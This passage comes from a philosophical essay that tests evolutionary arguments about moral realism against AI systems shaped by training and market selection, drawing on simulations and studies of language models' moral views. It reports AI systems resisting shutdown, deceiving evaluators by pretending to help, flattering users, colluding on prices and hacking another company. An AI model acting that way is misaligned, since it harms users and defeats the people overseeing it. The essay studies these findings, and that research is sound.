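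They have a good case that moral beliefs contain some knowledge about cooperation. An antirealist can agree, as Wilkins does. She can also condemn the upstream families as strongly as anyone, and denies only that her condemnation would be true regardless of anyone's attitudes. Astronomers could settle Pluto's status by a vote because little depended on it. But the villagers' choice of definition would determine whether the upstream families are wronging their neighbours, and they could not make that choice by studying harvests or finding that other villages take turns.

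## Whether fitness and value would coincide under non-biological selection

The third-factor replies start from creatures that evolved by leaving offspring, but people already select artificial intelligence (AI) systems in other ways. Training keeps the changes that raise a system's score on some objective. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (2025) calls this the most salient selection pressure on today's most powerful systems. Developers and users then keep the systems that suit them and replace the rest. For these systems, fitness means being copied, bought, kept in service or rewarded in training.

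We can test a bridge principle between fitness and value by applying it to an agent whose judgements about what is good have been shaped by non-biological selection. We can ask whether the principle still seems true of that agent, and whether it would make the agent's judgements true. Failure would not refute a realist who meant her principle to apply only to living things, but she would have to explain what is special about them.

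### Survival, pleasure, rights and cooperation

Enoch's principle is that survival is at least somewhat good. Software survives when people keep running it. Hendrycks (2023), in *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans*, uses web browsers to illustrate evolution outside biology. Chrome spread because users preferred it. Internet Explorer got a reputation for being slow and insecure, and Microsoft released its last version in 2022. Internet Explorer's survival would have been good only if the browser had been useful to someone.

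Hendrycks also imagines two AI systems, one that is easy to switch off and one so entangled in daily operations that nobody wants to switch it off. The entangled system is more likely to stay in service. If systems like it came to judge that they ought to keep running, Enoch's principle would support that judgment only if their survival was good. It is also unclear what would have to survive, since a company can delete one copy of a system while thousands of others carry on. Enoch could say that he meant only beings whose lives can go well or badly. That is sensible, but then the value lies in how lives go, and survival matters only as a means to it.

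Skarsaune's principle is that pleasure is usually good. In reinforcement learning, a system receives a number called a reward for what it does, and training makes highly rewarded behaviour more frequent. Heylighen's *The Evolutionary Origin of Values* (2026) argues that AI systems have preferences but feel no pleasure or pain. In his view, feelings belong to living things that must keep themselves alive. A bitter taste, for example, makes an animal spit out a berry before any poison can kill it. He argues that an AI system has nothing like this at stake, because if the electricity failed it would stop and do nothing to restore the supply. Many philosophers would disagree, because they think feeling depends on how a system is organised and not on whether it is alive.

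Skarsaune's principle has trouble whether or not reward is pleasure. If it is not, there is no pleasure to make the system's judgements true. If it is, designers can attach pleasure to almost anything. Hendrycks describes an agent trained to score points in a boat-racing game. It circled the same three targets, crashed into other boats and caught fire, and still outscored agents that followed the course. If points were pleasure, circling would have been good for this agent, and so would anything else its designers had chosen to reward. Real pleasure can also reinforce harmful behaviour. In a story Hendrycks retells, a dog in Paris got a steak in 1908 for saving a child from the Seine, and it was soon pushing children in to rescue them.

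Wielenberg's principle transfers best to non-biological selection, because it does not mention biology. It implies that any agent with the required mental faculties would have rights, however it came to exist, and would be correct to believe so. The weak point is his claim that only creatures with those faculties can believe that they have rights. A system trained on human writing can produce the sentence "I have a right not to be switched off" whether or not it has the faculties. Hendrycks suggests that some AIs may take on human traits that appeal to our compassion, and that governments might respond by granting them such a right. Selection could then favour AIs that claim rights, whether or not they have the faculties. Wielenberg can reply that a system can claim to have rights without believing it, but we would then find it hard to tell which agents his principle covers.

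The principle also leaves out a lot. Hendrycks imagines AIs with a morality like Kant's that treat every being that can reason as an end. These AIs would be obliged not to lie to people or kill them, but they might not care whether people flourished.

Brosnan's version of the argument depends on cooperation promoting well-being. When two foragers share food, both are better off. If two programs that cannot be better or worse off cooperate, they affect only the well-being of others, and may reduce it. Pilgrim, Krupenye and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Evolution in a Simple Simulated Market*, mention an experiment by Tian in which AI agents colluded on prices, which is cooperation at the buyers' expense. Lo and Zhao (2026), in *The Coevolution and Coexistence of Humans and AI*, cite a test at OpenAI in which about 700 of some 1,200 agents took part in breaking into the systems of another company,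 Hugging Face, though it is hard to say whom this benefited.

### The Price equation

Whether selection favours good norms depends on whether the agents that follow them spread. The Price equation, which George Price published in 1970, describes how selection changes the average of any trait. Hendrycks points out that it contains no reference to genes, so we can apply it to anything that people copy. Its simplest form is:

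change in the average trait = covariance of fitness with the trait / average fitness

The covariance is positive if variants with more of the trait tend to leave more copies, and negative if they tend to leave fewer. Suppose a company has equal numbers of four versions of a chatbot, and we score each from 1 to 4 for the moral value of how it treats people.

| Version | Moral value | Copies in the next generation |
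|---|---|---|
| Tells users unwelcome truths and suggests when to stop | 4 | 1 |
| Tells the truth if users ask for it | 3 | 1 |
| Flatters users | 2 | 2 |
| Flatters users and makes them feel guilty for leaving | 1 | 4 |

Average fitness is 2 and average moral value is 2.5. The covariance is the average of fitness times value, 3.75, minus the product of the two averages, 5, which gives −1.25. Dividing by average fitness gives a change in average moral value of −0.625. Counting gives the same result, since the eight new copies have a total value of 15 and therefore an average of 1.875, which is 0.625 below 2.5. If the numbers of copies had been 4, 2, 1 and 1 instead, the average would have risen by 0.625.

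A third-factor reply requires this covariance to be positive in the environment that shaped the agents in question. Even if it was positive for our ancestors, that is no evidence of its sign for the chatbots.

The simple form assumes that copies are exactly as good as their originals. The full equation adds a term for changes during copying. For example, if developers improved every copy by 0.7, average value would rise by 0.075, even though selection alone would lower it.

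Pilgrim and colleagues' experiment shows how easily the sign can change. They gave populations of twenty AI agents difficult arithmetic problems for 25 rounds. The agents used the same language model and differed only in their instructions. Each started with 1,000 units of currency and earned 100 for any answer. When an agent went bankrupt, another run of the model wrote instructions for its replacement by varying those of a profitable agent.

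In one market, a wrong answer cost 500 units, and average accuracy rose from 37 to 94 per cent. In the other, wrong answers cost nothing, but agents paid for every token, or piece of text, they produced. Accuracy fell from 37 to 10 per cent, although nobody had set out to reward mistakes. Agents that wrote less also calculated less carefully, so selection for brevity reduced accuracy. No agent knew the payment rule or received feedback, so none could have planned this.

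The researchers also ran a version without selection, removing agents at random. Accuracy rose from 38 to 67 per cent. The rise was not statistically significant with ten runs, but it may mean that the rewriting itself tended to improve the instructions, which would be an example of the extra term in the full equation. Arithmetic differs from morality in that we can mark a sum without relying on disputed values. But if honest answers took longer or lost customers, a market could harm honesty in the same way without anyone paying for lies.

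### Wild and domesticated machines

Hendrycks argued in 2023 that competition would usually make the covariance between fitness and value negative. According to the biologist Richard Lewontin, natural selection occurs whenever variants differ, later ones resemble earlier ones, and some spread more than others. Hendrycks thought that AI systems would meet all three conditions, and that competition between companies and between armies would make selection intense. An agent told not to get caught breaking the law has more options than one told not to break it, so it will tend to do better. He expected the most successful agents to deceive people, seek power and resist being switched off.

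Hendrycks called such agents selfish, but he did not mean that they would necessarily intend harm. A lion that kills another male's cubs is selfish in his sense because the killing helps to spread its genes. He also rejected the idea that we should welcome whatever evolution produces. He argued that fitness is not well-being and that AIs caught in endless arms races might suffer too.

Hendrycks thought we could count on moral reasoning by AIs to protect us only if reason can discover moral truths, those truths are good for humans, and AIs would act on them. He thought it reckless to rely on all three assumptions. Third-factor realists have an additional problem with the first, because they explain our own moral reliability by what selection favoured in our ancestors, and that explanation does not extend to agents that selection has shaped for something else.

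Boudry and Friederich, in *The Selfish Machine?*, reply that AI development so far looks more like domestication than like evolution in the wild. Breeders choose which animals reproduce, and often choose docile ones. Developers similarly have some idea of what a change will do, and they can redesign a system instead of waiting for small variations to accumulate. So even ruthless competition between companies need not produce ruthless machines. But Boudry and Friederich agree with Hendrycks that superintelligent AIs could be very dangerous if they "went feral" and reproduced without human supervision. In *Why AI Is Not About to Go Feral* (Quillette, 2026), Boudry still calls Darwinian selection a proven way of producing selfish and aggressive creatures.

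The Living Library's *Evolvable AI*, a summary of a paper by Viktor Müller, Luc Steels and Eörs Szathmáry, describes a similar distinction between "breeder" scenarios, in which people control reproduction, and "ecosystem" scenarios, in which selection arises from an open environment. The HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research reports that Müller, Steels and Szathmáry want the reproduction of AI systems to stay under complete human control. *A mathematical theory of evolution for self-designing AIs* (2026) predicts that people will decide, at least at first, which systems get computing resources. Much of the disagreement with Hendrycks is therefore about how long people will control the selection of AI systems.

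Domestication is a good answer to the fear of domineering machines, but it gives third-factor realists less than they need, because a docile system can have very poor values. Breeders select for what they want, which may not be good. Heylighen also thinks that selection for usefulness makes AI submissive, but he says it makes AI sycophantic too, and he cites reports of people who became psychotic or killed themselves after chatbots encouraged their delusions.

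Breeders can also be fooled. In one of Lo and Zhao's models, evaluators misjudge 10 per cent of the systems they inspect and restrict the copying of any that seem selfish. Helping people reduces a system's growth by 10 per cent, and successfully pretending to help reduces it by 15 per cent. Helpful systems do best if the penalty is a 30 per cent cut in copies. Pretenders do best if the cut is 90 per cent, because evaluators never catch them but sometimes punish helpful systems by mistake.

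### Joint work and attention

Selection can favour much better norms among agents that have to work repeatedly with each other and with people. Lo and Zhao describe how this could happen even if helping people slows a system's growth. Systems that use the same technology may all fail at once, and people may then restore mainly the ones that have helped them.

Suppose, using invented numbers, that selfish systems double in each normal generation and helpful ones multiply by 1.8. After nine generations, a shared failure strikes, and people restore 80 per cent of the helpful systems and 10 per cent of the selfish ones. Each original helpful system then has about 159 descendants and each selfish one about 51. If the selfish systems could restore half their number without human help, each original one would have 256 descendants, and selection would favour selfishness again. The same would happen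 if people could not tell the two kinds apart and restored equal shares of both.

Lo and Zhao find the same two conditions in their model: people must direct their help accurately, and AIs must continue to need it. Even when both hold, selection may not favour enough help for people. In one simulation with fully dependent AIs, selection favoured helping people with 20 per cent of actions, but people needed 32 per cent to keep growing once AIs were numerous. In another, AIs could partly restore themselves, and the result depended on when failures occurred. From the same starting position, the AIs became helpful enough for people to thrive in only 52 per cent of 1,000 runs.

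Vallstrom (2026) argues more hopefully, in *Cooperative Evolutionary Pressure and Diminishing Returns Might Explain the Fermi Paradox*, which first appeared in 2024, that advanced AIs would face the same pressure to cooperate as living things. Like Binmore, he regards food sharing as insurance against bad luck. Hadza hunters in Tanzania, for example, caught large game on average only once in 37 hunting days during the wet season. Vallstrom adds that extra resources bring less benefit as one gets richer, so sharing should become easier with wealth. This might explain why we see no sign of civilisations that have colonised whole galaxies, since they would have had little to gain from expanding that far.

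The lack of visible alien civilisations is weak evidence for this, because there may be none to see. The argument also depends on what counts as a benefit. A second house adds less to a person's well-being than the first, but a second data centre may run as many copies of an AI as the first. If fitness is the number of copies, returns may diminish much more slowly than they do for well-being.

Pressure on AIs to cooperate also need not extend to cooperating with people. Hendrycks accepts that AIs might cooperate with one another, but thinks they would have little reason to cooperate with people once we had nothing to offer, just as we rarely cooperate with ravens. Vallstrom expects advanced AIs to help when someone asks and helping requires little of them, but not to intervene everywhere, and says we would not blame them for failing to help the Neanderthals. The experimental evidence is mixed.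 Pilgrim and colleagues describe a 2024 study by Vallinder and Hughes in which AI agents could give resources to one another, and the more successful half survived each generation. Cooperation increased among agents built on one company's model, did not reliably increase with another's, and decreased with a third's.

Agents selected for holding attention would probably develop different norms. An honest adviser who solves a listener's problem in five minutes then loses his attention, which a flatterer may hold all evening. Pilgrim and colleagues cite a 2025 study by El and Zou, who found that training AI agents to win an audience's approval also made them behave more harmfully. The table gives the norms we might expect in each environment.

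| Subject | Repeated joint work | Holding attention |
|---|---|---|
| Truth | Be accurate, because partners will find out | Say whatever keeps people listening |
| Help | Return it, and avoid those who never do | Give it in ways that bring people back |
| Disagreement | Point out mistakes before they spoil the work | Avoid it, unless anger keeps people interested |
| Parting | Finish the job and let the partner go | Discourage people from leaving |
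| Those with nothing to offer | No definite norm | Ignore them |

Most people would prefer the norms of joint work, but even these leave out anyone who cannot contribute.

### How far a bridge principle extends

Third-factor realists therefore have to decide which agents their principles cover. If Enoch limits his to creatures like us, it has no false implications about browsers or chatbots, but our own reliability starts to look lucky, like that of a thermometer that happens to be stuck at the right temperature. Companies already select agents for traits other than biological fitness, and an agent selected for holding attention might be as intelligent as we are and as sure of its values, yet badly wrong. Enoch could answer that human beings could never have evolved by competing for customers, but this would show that our values were inevitable without showing that they were true.

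Limiting the principle to beings that can feel would be less arbitrary. If Heylighen is right that feelings evolved to warn animals of harm, it is less of a coincidence that pleasure and survival go together in animals. But the principle would still cover any artificial agents that could feel, and a designer might make them enjoy deceiving us. Their feelings would then be a poor guide to what they ought to do.

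If the principle instead covers every agent that selection has shaped, we are no longer a special case and there is no luck to explain, but the principle looks false. It implies that there is something good about making lonely people feel guilty for logging off, just because chatbots that do this leave more copies. A realist could reply that Enoch says only "somewhat good" and that the harm outweighs the good. But a principle that weak could not show that an agent's judgements about what to do are mostly right. Wielenberg's principle can cover every rational agent without looking false in this way, but it supports only their beliefs about their own rights.

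The realist might try to avoid both problems by saying that her principle applies wherever fitness and moral value have a positive covariance. This would pick out the right environments, but it assumes the match between fitness and value that she was trying to explain. We also need moral scores to calculate the covariance, and the scores in the chatbot example came from our own moral beliefs. If the most successful chatbot scored the four versions 1, 2, 3 and 4, in the order of the table, the covariance would be +1.25, implying that selection had raised average moral value by 0.625.

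## What each position predicts for artificial minds

In the chatbot example, we needed our own moral beliefs to judge whether selection had improved the chatbots. But researchers could also use artificial minds to test those beliefs, because they could build minds that share neither our ancestry nor our culture. If such minds arrived at human norms, common descent and copying could not explain the agreement.

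Four of the positions discussed so far make predictions about artificial minds: Huemer's intuitionist realism (on which minds discover moral truths by reasoning), Enoch's third-factor realism, the cooperation-based naturalism of Sterelny and Fraser, and Street's debunking antirealism. The table applies each position to systems trained on human text and to agents evolved from scratch. The evolved agents are programs that start with random settings and no human data, and change because the more successful ones leave more copies.

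| Position | Trained on human text | Evolved, and need one another | Evolved, and do not need one another |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intuitionist realism | Human norms, which better reasoners correct | Norms of cooperation, and in time fair treatment of those with nothing to offer | The same moral truths, if the agents reason well enough |
| Third-factor realism | Human norms, with human biases | Norms that help the agents survive, true so far as their survival is good | Concern for their own survival, and probably none for others |
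| Cooperation-based naturalism | Human norms, including much that is true about cooperation | Norms that sustain cooperation, many of them true | Few moral norms or none |
| Debunking antirealism | Human norms, none of them independently true | Norms that raise fitness | Few norms or none, or norms that seem strange to us |

All four positions predict that systems trained on human text will express human norms, because the text is full of them. Intuitionists also expect that as the systems reason better, they should correct some of the moral errors in the text, as intuitionists think human reformers did. On the third-factor view, the systems are reliable only indirectly, because they copy people, whom selection led to value good things. They should therefore also copy people's bias towards their own group. Naturalists expect the systems to give sensible advice about sharing an irrigation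 canal, since people have written down much of what they know about cooperation. Debunkers expect the same advice but think its correctness depends on our attitudes.

The models of selection suggest that agents that evolve from scratch and need one another should come to return favours and avoid injuring their partners. The naturalist would count many of these norms as true, and the debunker would call them merely useful. For the third-factor realist, the norms' truth depends on whether what spreads in that environment is also good. The intuitionist also expects that, if the agents reason well enough, they will eventually see that those who can't return a favour matter too.

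Naturalists and debunkers expect few moral norms among agents that gain nothing from one another, because such agents have no cooperation to sustain. Under Enoch's principle, such an agent might be right to value its own survival, but the principle gives no reason to expect it to care about anyone else. Intuitionists, however, should expect these agents to reach the same moral truths as cooperative ones, just as both would find the same prime numbers.

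The last three positions therefore predict much the same conduct and disagree mainly about whether the resulting norms are true. Studying artificial minds might show whether intuitionists are right but is unlikely to settle the dispute among the others.

### When moral truth would change behaviour

The intuitionist's prediction about solitary agents requires both realism and the further assumption that an agent who recognises a moral truth will be motivated to act on it. Müller and Cannon argued that a superintelligent system built to make paperclips could also reason about ethics, and so would realise that it should not kill everyone to make more of them. In *AI, orthogonality and the Müller-Cannon instrumental vs general intelligence distinction*, the mathematician Olle Häggström (2021) replies that a system whose only goal is to win games of Go might respond "Yes, but so what" after working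 out that killing everyone would violate the Ten Commandments.

He argues that realism would lead such a system to behave morally only if moral truths exist, any sufficiently intelligent agent can learn them, and knowing them compels the agent to act on them. He calls this combination the "Moral Realism Tall Order" and doubts that it holds.

Realism as defined here includes the first condition and a weak form of the second, that we can know some moral truths, but not the third. Railton, for example, is a realist who thinks Hume's knave understands justice but doesn't care about it. Suppose a realist is certain that moral truths exist, but gives a probability of 0.5 to the claim that any intelligent agent can learn them, and 0.5 to the claim that an agent who learned them would act on them. She should then give moral behaviour in a solitary machine a probability of 0.25. If its probability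 under antirealism is 0.01, observing such behaviour would favour realism by 25 to 1, while its absence would count against realism by only about 1.3 to 1.

A machine that met all three conditions might still not share our values. Häggström recalls Nick Bostrom's suggestion that if pleasure is the only good, a superintelligent system might have strong moral reasons to turn all available matter, including us, into whatever produces the most pleasure. Hendrycks adds that neither philosophers nor the public agree on which moral code is best, so we could not predict what AI systems would do if they discovered the correct one. To make a testable prediction, an intuitionist therefore has to say which moral claims she thinks are true.

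Häggström also describes a picture of convergence, credited to Stuart Armstrong, in which a system's goals trace a path through the space of possible goals as the system revises them. If any level of intelligence can go with any goal, nearly every point could be the end of a path. If the Tall Order holds, every path ends at the goal that morality prescribes. There could also be a moderate number of end points, which an antirealist can accept, since there may be only a few sets of goals that an agent would be content with after reflection. Finding that many systems ended up with similar goals would therefore not establish realism.

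### Shared truth and shared problems

In *Against Coercion* (2026), the philosopher Maria Sekatskaya distinguishes two ways AI systems might come to share our values without being forced to. One depends on moral realism. A human, an AI and an extraterrestrial who prove the same theorem get the same result, and if moral truths are like mathematical ones, all three might also agree about morality. Sekatskaya thinks this gives only "a decent chance" of agreement, partly because it is unclear what the moral truths are and how anyone discovers them. She also thinks free agents can recognise an obligation and ignore it, so she would reject Häggström's third condition. A system that did act on moral truth would also have to disobey its designers wherever their values were mistaken.

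The other way is convergent evolution. Sekatskaya suggests that any intelligent social beings may adopt certain norms because these are stable ways of cooperating. A group without a rule against killing its own members, for example, would probably die out. She adds that the agents must live in a society where cooperation continues to benefit everyone.

These two explanations make different predictions about AIs that no longer need us. An AI that respects people because it has discovered that they matter should continue to respect them, but one that respects them because cooperation benefits it may stop.

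Sekatskaya also describes how AI systems could get a moral sense from human writing and from training that rewards cooperative answers. By the definitions used here, this is inheritance or copying rather than convergence. She then asks why a system able to rewrite itself would not later delete its moral sense. She compares deleting it to taking a pill that would make people stop caring about babies. Anyone who cares about babies would refuse the pill, even for a reward, and an AI might keep its moral sense for the same reason.

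This is a good reason to think an AI's moral values could last, but it does not help us tell whether they are true. As Häggström points out, a system devoted to paperclips would also usually refuse to change its goal, because changing it would lead to fewer paperclips.

### How far language models agree

Language models, the systems behind today's chatbots, are the only artificial minds whose moral opinions researchers have studied in much detail. Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (*Utility Engineering*, 2025) asked 23 of them to choose between pairs of outcomes from a list of 500, such as receiving a pet parrot or AIs gaining the legal right to own property. From each model's choices, the researchers estimated how much it valued every outcome. The more capable the models were, the more similar their values were.

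Some of these values were disturbing. OpenAI's GPT-4o made choices that implied it would trade about ten American lives for one Japanese life, and that it valued its own well-being above that of a middle-class American. Few realists would call such values moral discoveries. The values may also be less stable than they look, since *LLMs Contain Multitudes* (2026) found that models' preferences between countries changed with the setting in which researchers deployed them.

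Later studies found close agreement on more ordinary moral questions. In *Agreement Is Not Alignment*, Machidon, Centa Strahovnik and colleagues (2026) gave 500 short cases to people and to seven models. The questions included whether an act was wrong and whether an excuse was reasonable. Three leading models, from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, agreed with one another 91.2 per cent of the time on average, compared with 88.1 per cent for the human annotators.

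The models also gave more similar reasons than people did. When models or annotators judged an everyday act wrong, they chose their reasons from ten principles, such as harm or broken promises. Machidon and colleagues measured the overlap between two sets of choices by dividing the number of principles in both by the number in either. The average was 0.69 between leading models, 0.42 between people, and 0.35 between people and models. So the models justified their judgements in a similar way, which people only partly shared.

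*Knowing But Not Doing* (2026) gave 3,000 dilemmas to ten American and Chinese models and found that the values behind their choices correlated at 0.99 or higher for every pair of models. The study sorted values into ten broad types, so two models could favour the same types overall and still disagree about many particular dilemmas. The models' answers to a questionnaire about their values correlated with their choices at only 0.32 on average, compared with 0.41 for people, so it is not obvious whether we should treat the answers or the choices as the models' moral beliefs.

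Other research found larger differences. In *Differences in the Moral Foundations of Large Language Models*, Kirgis (2025) asked 21 models from six developers to rate how wrong people's behaviour was in 116 short scenes, such as a girl laughing at a student who forgets her lines in a play. Models from the same developer tended to give similar ratings, and OpenAI's were especially lenient about disloyalty. For almost every developer, the larger and more capable models' ratings were further from the average American's. These models gave more weight to care, fairness and liberty and less to loyalty and authority.

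Huemer might take this last result as support, since more capable models should be more liberal if liberal values are correct and better reasoners discover them. But developers also train their models to be considerate and inoffensive, and may do this more thoroughly with their best ones. Kirgis notes that the clustering by developer would fit this kind of explanation, though the study can't establish the cause. *Do LLMs Have Values?* (2026) likewise attributes models' values to training signals that amplify whatever people describe most favourably. It found that most leading models are at the socially approved extreme of human values, and that proprietary models deviate from the human average about twice as much as models that anyone can download.

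### Why their agreement counts for little

Mazeika and colleagues suspect that models' values converge because developers train them on much of the same text. This is Galton's problem in an extreme form, since the models' common source is a large part of everything people have written. *From Stability to Inconsistency* (2025) found that models consistently put care and fairness first and rarely chose loyalty or sanctity. It notes that these priorities roughly match the morality of rich, educated Western societies, where much of the training text comes from.

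Models trained on different text express different values. *Wieszcz-XIX* (2026) describes models trained only on Polish writing from before 1918. When researchers gave two of them the period phrase "The Jewish question in Galicia", one produced the stock character of a Jewish tavern-keeper who spreads drunkenness, and the other invented alarming population figures. These models had plainly absorbed the prejudices of their sources, although the phrase made such responses likely, and a neutral opening led to a birth notice instead.

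Models also tend to make the same mistakes on questions with known answers. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that on one set of tests, when two models both answered wrongly, they gave the same wrong answer 60 per cent of the time. If each question had three wrong options and the models chose among them at random, this would happen a third of the time. More accurate models made more similar mistakes, even when they had different designs. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) compared forecasts by models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google on 568 questions whose outcomes were later known, and found correlations of 0.74 to 0.82 between their errors. It suggests that overlapping training text, similar training from human feedback and similar architecture may be the causes.

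If common causes shaped the models' moral judgements this strongly, with a correlation of about 0.8, ten models would count as about 1.2 independent ones by the formula used earlier for societies. Even that figure may be too high, because none of the ten is independent of us.

A realist could reply that models also learned arithmetic from human text, and the arithmetic they learned is correct. If people have discovered moral truths, models trained on our writing should have learned those too. That is quite possible, but the models would then only be repeating evidence we already have. All four positions predict that systems trained on human text will express human norms, so finding that they do gives us almost no reason to prefer one position to another.

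### Simulated foragers

Researchers have also used language models to simulate moral evolution. In *Why Are We Moral?* (Zhou, Tang and colleagues, 2025), models played hunter-gatherers who could collect plants, hunt together, share food, rob, fight and have children. Each of the 20 runs began with eight agents, two of each moral type. Universal agents cared about everyone, reciprocal agents about those who cared in return, kin-focused agents about their families, and selfish agents only about themselves. The table shows how many runs still had living members of each type after 80 steps.

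| Setting | Runs | Universal | Reciprocal | Kin-focused | Selfish |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plentiful food, visible moral types | 8 | 4 | 2 | 6 | 2 |
| Scarce food | 4 | 2 | 3 | 0 | 1 |
| Less time to communicate | 4 | 2 | 3 | 0 | 1 |
| Hidden moral types | 4 | 4 | 2 | 2 | 0 |

Overall, universal agents survived in 12 runs, reciprocal agents in 10, kin-focused agents in 8 and selfish agents in 4. Zhou and colleagues conclude that selection favoured cooperation. They also suggest that universal agents do best when agents' characters are hard to judge, because they spend no time judging and other agents don't mistake them for cheats. The runs with hidden types support this. But when agents had less time to communicate, reciprocal agents survived in three runs and universal agents in two. With four runs in a setting, differences this small could easily be due to chance.

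The simulation had much human morality built in from the start. The researchers wrote the four moral types into the agents' instructions, and children inherited their parents' type without mutation, so selection could change how common each type was but could not produce a new one. The agents' reasoning came from language models, which had already learned from human text how generous and selfish people behave. Repeating the first setting with two other language models gave similar results, but those models had also learned from human text.

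The rules of the simulated world also put selfish agents at a disadvantage. Children were born weak and usually needed their parents to feed them, but the researchers defined selfish agents as ones that have children and give them nothing. Selfish agents that fed their own children might have done better. So the simulation helps us compare human moral types under different conditions, but it doesn't show whether minds without our history would develop any of them.

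### Moral norms from rewards

An earlier attempt used the theory of reinforcement learning. Garrido-Merchán and Lumbreras-Sancho (2023), in *From computational ethics to morality*, did not run a simulation. They argued from three known theorems that an objective ethic exists and that people can learn it. They describe a person as an agent who observes the state of the world, acts and receives a reward. A policy is a rule that says what to do in each state, and its value is the total reward it can be expected to bring:

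value of a policy = expected value of *r*₀ + *γr*₁ + *γ*²*r*₂ + …

Here *r*₀ is the first reward, *r*₁ the next and so on, and *γ* is a number below 1 that gives later rewards less weight. If there are finitely many states and actions and the rewards are bounded, some policy is at least as good as every other from every starting point. Under further conditions, an agent that keeps trying every action in every state will learn how valuable each action is in each state. Garrido-Merchán and Lumbreras-Sancho call the best policy the objective ethic.

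The mathematics is sound, but it would apply just as well if the agent were rewarded for cruelty. There would then be a best policy for being cruel, and the agent could learn it by trial and error. The theory's moral content therefore has to come from the choice of rewards. Garrido-Merchán and Lumbreras-Sancho acknowledge that their theory needs more work here, and they suggest that different cultures may have different rewards. They argue that if the reward is human survival, there is an objectively best policy for securing it. That may be so, but, as with Enoch's principle, a realist would still have to show that survival is good.

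In two studies that trained agents by reinforcement learning, the designers supplied much of the morality they later observed through what they chose to reward. In *Learning social norms enhances compatibility in dynamic human-AI coordination* (2026), agents played a game in which a pedestrian and a vehicle have to avoid each other. Agents rewarded only for completing the task coordinated poorly. Those also rewarded for being predictable and for taking account of the other side's values and advantages did much better. In *Operationalising Rawlsian Ethics for Fairness in Norm-Learning Agents* (2024), agents could help one another by throwing berries. Some cooperative norms developed without special encouragement, but the norms covered a wider range of circumstances when the designers built in an ethic based on the philosopher John Rawls's work.

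### An experiment without human data

Researchers could begin with a modest test using language models trained only on old text. *A Language Model from 1913* (2026) compares several models whose training text ends at dates between 1875 and 1930. In *Time Machine Experiments* (2026), people questioned a model trained on English text from before 1930 and then tried to predict its verdicts on 12 moral questions. A new study could train such models to reason better, using only mathematics and logic, and check whether their moral views changed. If models trained on separate collections of old text all came to reject prejudices found throughout their sources, this would give some support to intuitionism.

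The support would not be very strong, because the old text also contains the reformers' arguments. Cobbe, for example, campaigned for women's suffrage and against experiments on live animals long before 1913. The models might only be making the views in their sources more consistent, which Hopster thinks people can do without perceiving any moral truth.

A better experiment would use no human data. Researchers could start many populations of simple agents with random settings and let them evolve in simulated worlds, where agents leave more copies if they gather more food but get no reward for being fair or kind. The populations would never meet, so they could not copy one another's norms. They might still develop the same norms because they shared a learning method or a kind of world, so the researchers would have to vary both.

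They would also vary the pressures on the agents. In some worlds, agents could get food only by working together, and in others each could easily feed itself. Some populations would contain visible groups, like the greens and yellows in the division game. To distinguish norms from habits, the researchers could look for agents that punish rule-breakers at a loss to themselves. Agents could do this without believing that anything is wrong, so the researchers would also need to interpret any signals the agents had developed.

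Defenders of each position would have to write down their predictions before the experiment began. The table gives some that they might make.

| Test | Intuitionist realism | The other three positions |
|---|---|---|
| Agents can get food only by working together | They return favours | They return favours |
| Agents belong to visible groups | Groups eventually share equally | Groups share unequally in many populations |
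| Working together stops being useful | Agents keep some duties to former partners | Most such duties disappear |
| Solitary agents meet weak strangers who have food | They leave the strangers alone | They take the food |

The first test cannot distinguish between the positions, although existing simulations come closest to it. The last test is the most informative. Suppose intuitionists give a solitary population a 0.6 chance of leaving the strangers alone, and everyone else gives it a 0.1 chance. If six out of ten independent populations left them alone, the result would favour intuitionism by about 1,800 to 1, while if only one did, it would count against intuitionism by about 250 to 1. The researchers would need to check that the agents had not just learned to avoid anything unfamiliar, for example by seeing whether they also ignored unguarded food in strange containers.

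The experiment would not settle the dispute among the other three positions, because their defenders can all use the same models of selection to predict which norms will spread.

An intuitionist whose prediction failed could say that the agents were not intelligent enough to recognise moral truths. To keep this from excusing every failure, she would have to say in advance how intelligent they need to be. Huemer compares moral reasoning to mathematics, so he could reasonably accept agents that had worked out some mathematics for themselves and could follow a long proof, which takes far more intelligence than foraging. The systems that can now discuss ethics learned to do so from human text, and agents that evolve without such text communicate with a few simple signals at most. Until researchers can produce agents that reason well without learning from humans, they can test the predictions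 about cooperation but not the one that would best distinguish intuitionism from its rivals.
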